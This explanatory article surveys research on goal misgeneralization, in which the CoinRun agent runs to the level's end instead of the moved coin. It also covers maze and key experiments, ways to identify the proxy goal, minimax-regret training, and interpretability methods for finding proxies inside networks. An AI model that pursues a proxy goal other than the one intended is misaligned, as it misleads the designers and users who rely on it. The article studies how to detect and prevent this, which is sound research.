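# Tracing proxy goals inside agents that learned the wrong goal

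## CoinRun and what it means to learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging hazards competently. Watching the agent in training could not have revealed this, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same moves there. Researchers have therefore examined the neural networks of such agents to find what drives them toward the wrong goal.

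### Reinforcement learning, actor and critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, and a neural network that implements this rule is a policy network. The CoinRun network takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and outputs a probability for each of 15 actions. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

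Reward often comes long after the moves that earned it. A near-perfect CoinRun player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level and gets nothing until the last one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training method behind the best-known CoinRun agents, copes with the delay by training two outputs together. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, written V(s) for a situation s. After a move that leads from s to s′ and earns reward r, the training program computes

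δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, set at 0.999 for CoinRun, makes distant rewards count slightly less. A positive δ means that the move turned out better than the critic's estimate, and the program makes that move more likely; a negative δ makes it less likely. (In practice the program uses a weighted sum of this δ and those of the steps that follow.) Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a brake: once an action's probability has shifted by about a fifth in the favoured direction, the training objective offers no gain for shifting it further in the same update.

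In CoinRun, the reward r is zero until the agent reaches the coin, so most of what the actor learns along the way depends on rises and falls in the critic's estimate. After training, the agent plays using only the actor.

### The game and the moved coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to test whether game-playing agents learn skills or merely memorize levels. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the number of levels is practically unlimited. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin sits at the far right, past obstacles that kill the character on contact. Some of the obstacles move. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

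Memorization was common. With the better of two network designs, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap nearly disappeared, and agents solved 98% of both. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues then included a harder version of the game, with saws, pacing enemies and deadly chasms, in Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

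The demonstration that made CoinRun known in AI safety used that version. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still cleared the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Memorization is an unlikely explanation because there were so many training levels.

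An agent that only runs right will bump into some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it, and found that their agent missed it somewhat less often. The agent may therefore have kept a slight tendency to go for the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it took coins only by luck. Videos on their companion page, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the agent going to the end of the level, where the episode eventually times out with no reward.

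Both groups' networks could learn about coins. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the DeepMind replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was.

### Intended goal, proxy and distinguishing level

The intended goal is what the designers rewarded and wanted the agent to pursue, here reaching the coin. A proxy goal, or proxy, is a different goal that earns the same reward in training, here moving right. "Go to the wall" also fits the basic result, so it takes further experiments to settle which proxy the CoinRun agent learned. A distinguishing level is one in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour.

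Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized these ideas in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They treat a goal as a reward function and compare the policies that are optimal under each goal in a given level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount. The words "at least one" matter because policies that are optimal for the proxy can differ on the intended goal. If the coin is halfway along the level, one policy that runs right perfectly may jump over it while another lands on it.

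An ordinary CoinRun level is non-distinguishing, since an agent can't reach the end without reaching the coin. The original CoinRun training used only such levels, which never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy well. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not help either. If the return, meaning the total reward from a level, is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average return is therefore within α of the best possible. In practice, training stops at a policy that is good enough, say within ε of the best, and the policy that pursues the proxy meets that standard if α is no larger than ε.

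A badly written reward causes a different problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the in-game score as the reward. The layout of the targets let the agent pile up points without finishing the race. The agent did what its reward encouraged, so the fault lay in the reward. The CoinRun reward has no such fault. It rewards only collecting coins, and the agent scores badly on it when the coin is moved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in the *International AI Safety Report*, which still uses the coin agent to illustrate goal misgeneralization.

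Goal misgeneralization also differs from capability failure, in which an agent does badly because its skills no longer work. Shah and colleagues produced a capability failure by flipping the image that an agent in a 3D world received. The agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new setting together with behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like an unoptimized routine. They developed a formal test for the behaviour, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they set no threshold for how low the reward must be. The missing threshold matters little in a single CoinRun level, where the agent gets either 10 or nothing, but an average over many levels includes coins taken by accident. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving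 the intended goal in the new setting.

### The maze and key demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues built three more cases from Procgen games. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese appeared in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

A second maze tested whether the agent would follow colour or shape. The agent trained on a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

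In the third game, the agent collected keys and used up one to open each chest, earning reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

Agents do not always prefer colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, then offered them pairs of objects. For the 12 agents trained on a single object, shape tended to matter more than colour, and black mattered least of all the features. The proxy an agent learns evidently depends on the particular shapes and colours, and on details of the network and its training that nobody can yet identify in advance.

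### Why an agent might learn the proxy

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for an agent to learn the wrong goal. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills; otherwise it memorizes sequences of moves and fails when something changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterward. Both conditions are easy to meet, since real tasks usually demand varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They are not sufficient, because an agent trained under both could still learn to go for the coin.

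An agent can learn a proxy goal even when the proxy doesn't always lead to reward. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner of the maze, so that going to the corner no longer always found it. As the region grew, the agent performed better on fully random mazes, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, variety in just 2% of levels made a large difference, so the same amount may not work in every environment.

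They suggest that agents learn the proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is often easier to learn. It may depend on simpler features, or on features that the network and training method favour. It may also be denser, giving more frequent signs of progress, as when keys turn up more often than opened chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who care about food and love.

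They offer these as expectations and did not test them separately. In the Procgen paper, though, Cobbe and colleagues trained a CoinRun policy with its observations masked out, to see what score was possible without sight, and it averaged 5 out of 10. Since a level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, the policy reached the coin about half the time, presumably by running and jumping to the right. An agent early in training can therefore collect a good deal of reward before it has learned to recognize anything, and it must then learn to avoid saws, enemies and chasms. The image also scrolls with the character, so the coin is off screen for much of a level, but the agent can always try to move right.

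### What the training levels leave open

A network that heads for coins and one that heads right can play every training level equally well, so neither their behavior on those levels nor their reward will tell them apart. Moving the coin quickly distinguishes them, but someone has to think of that test. Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. The assistant learned to book restaurants for meetings, but its user wanted to meet wherever she preferred at the time.

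However, if the two networks behave differently once the coin moves, their weights must differ somewhere. An investigator might therefore be able to find the proxy in the network's internals before the coin moves, using only the training levels. Shah and colleagues list this kind of inspection as a possible remedy, a way to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. It may fail, though, because they define a goal by behaviour alone, so a network can have a goal without representing it internally. "Move right" might be a single identifiable feature, or it might be spread over many small habits that together make the agent run right.

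Nearly all the direct evidence comes from small networks. Each training run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and their actor and critic shared a single image-processing network. Small agents are useful here because a researcher can train many of them, knows exactly what each was rewarded for, and can check any claim about a proxy by changing the level. Brown and Young chose what they call a "deliberately controlled toy setting" for that reason, and trained 298 agents in it. Their broader concern is frontier AI systems, which go through several stages of training, some meant to shape the system's values.

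Small games are poor evidence of how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to misgeneralize, and the coin is in the same place in every CoinRun training level. Small games are better suited to testing inspection methods, because researchers can check the results against a known answer. If a method can't find "move right" in a network this small, when we already know the agent runs right, there is little reason to expect it to find an unknown goal in a large one.

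## Working out by experiment which goal the agent pursues

The CoinRun agent might be trying to move right, or it might be trying to reach the end wall. An investigator who searches the network for the wrong proxy may find nothing or misread what they find. Identifying the proxy therefore starts before the network search, with tests on levels where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

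| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end wall | If the goal is to move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Runs to the coin at the wall | The same | The same |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Runs on to the wall | Runs on to the wall |
| Coin moved, wall permeable | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Goes through the wall and carries on |

Moving the coin counts against the first goal but cannot separate the other two.

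### The permeable wall

To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall or to move right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stayed there, or come back after overshooting. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

Going through the wall is weak evidence by itself, because an agent whose goal was to stay pressed against a solid wall would also push right. It is stronger evidence that the agent kept moving right after it had passed the wall. Even so, the agent had never encountered the far side of an end wall in training, so its goal might have been to reach walls ahead of it, with running right as a fallback when there were none.

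In a typical episode, the critic's estimate of future reward peaked around time step 35, when the character stood just left of the wall, where the coin would normally have been, but the actor kept moving. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned the wall as its proxy, since its estimate hardly depended on whether a coin was visible, and that the actor had learned to move right. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

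The way the actor and critic train together suggests how this could happen. During training, the critic's estimate rises as the character nears the wall, which makes the actor more likely to move right. No training level lets the character past the wall, so the actor never gets feedback against going further. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could learn the wrong goal this way even from a critic that had learned the right one. A feature can therefore raise the critic's estimate without driving the agent's choices.

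"Move right" and "move away from the start" both still fit the agent's behavior, because the character always starts at the far left. A level that started the character at the right-hand end would distinguish the two.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intention in a way that captures the logic of such tests. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to prefer its action if another action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. A tester can apply this definition by guaranteeing the outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. The standard CoinRun agent still heads for the end of the level when a coin is placed directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude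 that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

They admit that the full definition would require checking every minimal set of outcomes that might together explain the behaviour, which is infeasible. The simpler test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason. It might still have been a small part of the reason.

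### Coins taken by accident

It is hard to measure how small a part coins play in the agent's behavior, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* in the standard way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This rate needs to be compared with that of an agent that ignores coins, because on its own it would suggest a fairly strong interest in them.

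In the invisible-coin baseline, the tester leaves the coin in the level but removes it from the image, then counts how often the agent runs into it. An agent can't respond to a coin it can't see, so this count gives the rate of accidents. If the same agent collects more coins when they are visible, the difference measures its response to seeing them. Using this comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent collected slightly more coins when they were visible, while Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in their replication.

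Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving diagonally down and right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. Over 50,000 levels, the sampling error in the trained agent's rate is about 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. They suggest that the trained agent did better because it avoided monsters and lava and got stuck less often. As evidence that it wasn't seeking coins, they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with a coin in view behind it.

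Their explanation is plausible, but comparing the agent with a random policy can't confirm it. A trained agent plays better than a random policy, so the 3.63 points could reflect skill, interest in the coin or both. The scene at the wall shows that the agent would not turn back for a coin, but it might still make a small detour for one just ahead. The invisible coin is the better control because it compares the same agent with and without a coin it can see. The two groups' results on that test differ slightly, but each may be right about its own agents, since the groups used different training algorithms and networks. The safest description is that the agent moves right and is, at most, weakly attracted to coins.

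### Colour, shape and the green channel

A reasonable name for a proxy can be wrong, as it was for the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent generalized by colour instead of shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined that conclusion in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and running over 10 million test episodes.

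They first found that objects often vanished from the original images when the program shrank them from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent. Lines vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so they redrew the objects in pure colours that survived the shrinking. They also used small mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

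They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and its training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several equally capable agents had no preference. When the experimenters swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. On that test alone, those agents would seem to care about shape.

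The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. The agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either. If it relies on the green grid, a red line is hard to see and the yellow gem stands out, but a green line shows up as clearly as the gem and also has the familiar shape. If it relies on the red grid, the green line is hard to see. Only incidental details of training, such as the background textures, favour one grid over the other.

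To test whether the colour channel explained the behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. If it did, agents that preferred a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second, less than the experimenters had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape as well as colour.

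Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behavior may hold for one trained copy and fail for another trained in the same way with a different seed. In the study's further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An investigator who tested a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it.

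A proxy may also lie between two named goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. Monsters were present for nearly all of each 25-step training episode. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. It still collected some apples, and its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters".

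Both cases affect what a search of the network can find. Someone looking for a "yellow" feature in the maze agent might find a detector for bright spots in the green grid and mislabel it "yellow" because it responds to every yellow object in the training levels. Only a test with a green or red object would expose the mistake.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

Once testers know which levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, they can add them to training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, sharply reduced the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that more randomization further reduced the cases in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, which they counted separately from deaths and stuck agents. A developer who suspects that the coin's position matters can therefore fix most of the problem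 by changing a few training levels, without looking inside the network, which is a demanding baseline for any method based on internals.

Some environments need a larger share of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001% to 10% in three simplified mazes. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner and in a version of the keys and chests game, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In a third maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this.

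Their alternative is minimax-regret training, which looks for distinguishing levels automatically. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the intended goal and the maximum runs over all policies π′. An agent that runs to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret. A second program, the adversary, picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps serving levels in which that is costly.

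In theory, training to minimize worst-case regret closes the gap that ordinary training leaves, because it scores a policy by its regret on the worst mixture of levels instead of by its average return. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it encounters in deployment. The guarantee can be weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun.

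In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods. The simpler one stores high-regret levels and replays them, and the other, called ACCEL, also makes edited copies. In the corner maze, both produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each level, it did so in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. In the dish maze, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training still fell short of what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

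The exact best return is rarely available outside such small mazes, so the practical version of the method uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a level. This estimate is too low if the agent has never played the level well. In the keys and chests game, this error made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. Maps of performance by cheese position also showed places where some of the trained agents still failed to collect the cheese.

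A tester who designs levels by hand has to think of the proxy first. Testers added the permeable wall because they wondered whether the agent wanted the wall, and the green line because they wondered about colour channels. Minimax-regret training removes this requirement because the adversary needs no description of the proxy. The training still needs either a supply of levels that includes some that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, or a way to edit ordinary levels so that they do. It also needs a reward that remains correct in those unusual levels.

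Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm owned by Aligned AI, a company where some of them worked. It compared images from the training levels with unrewarded images from 50 shifted levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm produced the proxy as a candidate without being told what to look for, but it needed images from levels where the coin had moved. If the goal and the proxy lead to the same behavior in every level available before deployment, none of these methods can tell them apart, and any evidence of the difference has to come from inside the network.

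## Finding features inside the CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020) examined the inside of a CoinRun agent to learn which objects it recognized and how each affected its outputs. They did this before Langosco and colleagues posted their moved-coin experiment, and they used ordinary levels, like an investigator who has no reason yet to suspect a proxy. It later turned out that their agent also runs past a moved coin. They chose a layer of the network, divided the critic's estimate among that layer's activations, grouped the results into a few features, and then removed a feature to check that the agent was using it.

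### The network and the choice of layer

The agent played the original version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. The original has nine actions, and two small squares in the top left corner of the image show the character's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey. The network needs these squares because it has no memory and receives one image at a time. Hilton and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion time steps, after which it solved more than 99% of levels.

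The image passes through five convolutional layers, called 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that shows where its pattern occurs. The first layer has 16 channels and the others have 32. Two dense layers follow, in which every unit takes all the previous layer's outputs as input. The last layer outputs ten numbers, one for the critic's estimate and one for each action, so the actor and critic share all the earlier layers.

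Hilton and colleagues adapted this design from a larger network with 12 convolutional layers. Cutting the number to five seemed to help more than any other change, because it concentrated the object detectors in layer 2b instead of spreading them over several layers. The team chose 2b because its features were the easiest to read. The earlier layers seemed to hold mostly memorized colour patterns, and the later ones held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. Anyone repeating the procedure on another network would have to try each layer.

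Choosing a layer this way favours some kinds of feature over others. Object detectors belong in the convolutional layers, but a tendency to move right might arise in the dense layers. Hilton and colleagues published interfaces only for the convolutional layers.

### Dividing the critic's estimate among the activations

If x is the image, A(x) is the activations it produces in the chosen layer, and F is the rest of the network up to the critic's output, then that output is V(x) = F(A(x)). Since only the coin earns reward, V(x) is in effect the estimated probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

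A crude attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient, meaning the rate at which the estimate changes as that activation changes. But the gradient at the final activations may differ from the gradient on the way there. The integrated gradients method averages it along a straight path from zero:

V(x) − F(0) = sum of the entries of [∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα] ⊙ A(x)

Here F(0) is the estimate when every activation in the layer is zero, α scales all the activations together from zero up to their actual values, ∇F is the list of gradients, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of the result is the attribution for one activation.

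Suppose a layer had only two features, a coin detector with activation c and a saw detector with activation s, and the rest of the network computed

F(c, s) = 0.6 + 0.1c − 0.05cs

For an image with c = 2 and s = 1, the estimate is 0.7, which is 0.1 above the baseline of 0.6. The gradient for the coin is 0.1 − 0.05s. Along the path it equals 0.1 − 0.05α, which averages 0.075, and multiplying by the coin's activation of 2 gives an attribution of 0.15. The gradient for the saw is −0.05c, which equals −0.1α along the path and averages −0.05. Multiplying by the saw's activation of 1 gives an attribution of −0.05. The two attributions add up to 0.1, which correctly matches the estimate's difference from the baseline. The crude method would have given 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.

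The example also shows that an attribution can easily be mistaken for the effect of removing a feature. If the coin detector stopped activating, the estimate would fall by 0.1, not by the 0.15 attributed to it. The numbers differ because the coin and the saw have a joint effect on the estimate, which the method splits equally between them. Predicting what happens without a feature therefore takes a separate experiment.

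Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. This gives a number for every channel at every position in the image. Most of these numbers contribute little. In one image they analysed, the ten largest accounted for more than 80% of the total, ignoring signs. Coins usually had positive attribution and hazards negative. The exceptions may occur because some things regularly appear together, such as coins and long walls at the end of every level.

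The same calculation works for any output, including the score for moving right, but most of the published analysis concerns the critic. The agent chooses its moves using only the actor, so attributions for the critic's output are at best indirect evidence about why the agent makes those moves.

### Grouping the attributions into features

Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the numbers to something readable. They sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play, computed the attributions for each, and arranged them in a table M with a row for every position in every image and a column for each of the 32 channels. The factorization approximates M as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers. Each row of H is a direction, a set of weights on the 32 channels, and W records how strongly each direction is present at each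 position. Because the directions can only add to one another, each one tends to correspond to a recognizable part of the image.

Attributions can be negative, so the researchers split them into positive and negative parts and entered these as separate rows. They also tried factorizing activations instead. Attributions gave more useful features when the researchers wanted only a few, because channels that respond strongly but hardly affect the critic drop out. Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels, so the factorization mainly picked out the channels that mattered.

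A person then has to name each direction. For each one, the researchers collected the image patches that produced the strongest responses and wrote a label. A factorization into four directions gave directions for saws, coins, enemies moving left, and "agent or enemy moving right". Another, with 16 directions taken from the activations, also included short and long walls, the ends of platforms, and the corners of boxes.

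A direction's strongest responses are not always typical of what it responds to. All the example patches for one direction, labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", contain saws, but the direction often responds to platforms with no saw on them. The coin direction also responds to the speed square in the top left corner when the square is white, which means that the character is moving right at full speed. Hilton and colleagues found this by looking for the strongest responses at each position separately.

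Hilton and colleagues treat that as one channel doing two unrelated jobs, though it could also be a trace of the proxy. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, and coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the network can use one channel for both jobs without the two interfering. Under either interpretation, the label "coin" leaves out part of what the direction responds to.

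The researchers also studied the features through the network's mistakes. They used the weighted sum of δ values from training to find moments when a move turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated. In one case, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall for a coin. In another, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching character, dressed in grey-blue, for a saw. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did. They suggest that the coin detector responds to a rough pattern of colours that is nearly always a coin in ordinary levels.

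### Why images made by gradient failed

Researchers often find out what a neuron in a photograph classifier responds to by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. This can produce a recognizable texture or object. On the CoinRun network, the same method produced only featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first.

To try to fix this, Hilton and colleagues shifted the image at random between steps, penalized extreme colours, changed the quantity that the search maximized, and retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork. None of these changes noticeably helped. They believe CoinRun requires little visual ability, so the network can identify objects from small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work on images from the game but behave unpredictably on the strange images that the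 search passes through. Patches from real play avoid the problem, but they can only show what occurs in the sampled levels.

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, had the same difficulty with a different kind of network, trained to predict CoinRun's reward from two consecutive images. It predicted well on ordinary play, with a mean squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. But for images optimized from noise, it predicted rewards averaging 700, when the highest possible reward in the game is 10. These images showed nothing more meaningful than pink patches turning cyan.

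Filan also trained probes, small models that predict a given fact from a network's activations, and found no accurate linear representation of the distance between the character and the coin. This network did not play the game, so the result is not direct evidence about agents, but it shows that a network can do well on ordinary levels without the representation an investigator would most naturally look for.

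One possible remedy is to restrict the search to realistic scenes. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues trained a second network to generate plausible sequences of play, then searched those sequences for ones that raised or lowered the agent's value estimate. Sequences also suit agents with memory, whose behaviour can't be explained from a single image. But a generator trained on ordinary levels would presumably keep producing coins beside the end wall, which limits its use for finding a proxy.

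### Removing a feature to test it

A readable label does not show that the agent uses the feature. To test that, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that everything after layer 2b was blind to one direction. If v is the direction, they built the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/|v|²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, and the second term picks out the part of the activations that lies along v. Multiplying by P therefore deletes that part and keeps the rest. With two channels and v = (1, 0), activations of (5, 2) become (0, 2). The researchers multiplied P into the weights of the next layer, so the edit is permanent and applies at every position. Because their directions were close to single channels, it amounts to roughly the same thing as disconnecting one channel.

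They made one edit for saws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels lost to each cause.

| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
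| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deaths from saws rose about 34-fold, and the agent otherwise played as well as before. The second edit was nearly as precise. It also raised deaths from enemies moving right, but some of these may be enemies that the agent failed to detect moving left and that then turned around. These results are much stronger evidence than the attributions because they show that features found through the critic also affect what the actor does.

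The last row of the table represents complete blindness to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible and left the network unedited, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit moved the agent only about two fifths of the way to that rate. Repeating the edit on further directions moved it about halfway, but going beyond that harmed the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting saws that the interface didn't find.

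The same could be true of a proxy. If an investigator deletes a "move right" feature and the agent still runs right, the feature may be irrelevant, or other features may do the same job. Hilton and colleagues did not report an edit for the coin.

### The diversity hypothesis

Readable features appeared only when the agent had trained on many levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on 100 levels, its critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. The features it used to make this estimate responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

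To measure the effect, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents on each. Two researchers then independently judged how many of each agent's features were readable, based on whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the critic made sense. The averages are below.

| Training levels | New levels solved | Features judged readable | Range of the four judgements |
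|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops readable features for an aspect of the game, such as its objects, if and only if training varies that aspect enough. Without that variety, the network can memorize, so training doesn't favor general features, and features that aren't general are unlikely to make sense to people. Variety doesn't guarantee readable features, though, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

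CoinRun fits the pattern. The program that generates levels varies the arrangement of objects, and the features the researchers could interpret were object detectors. The program uses only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules of movement, and the researchers could make little sense of the features for either.

The ratings are better evidence for the trend than for any particular percentage. For the same agent, trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features readable and the other judged 9% readable. The raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also tried to get readable images by varying the artwork and failed, which suggests that diversity may help only if the task requires the network to cope with it.

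If the hypothesis is right, a proxy goal should be hard to find. A coin detector should be readable, because coins appear among many different arrangements of walls and platforms. But the coin's place in the level never varies, so training never rewards the network for representing "reach the coin" and "move right" separately. Readable features are therefore least likely for this distinction. Varying the coin's position should make them more likely, but it would also largely prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

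### Sparse autoencoders

Picking out single channels works best when each object has its own channel, but often it doesn't. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities and a single quantity can spread over several coordinates. Sparse autoencoders, the newer way to obtain features, are meant to undo this mixing.

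A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to copy a layer's activations by way of a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. In the notation of Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, it turns activations x into a code z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

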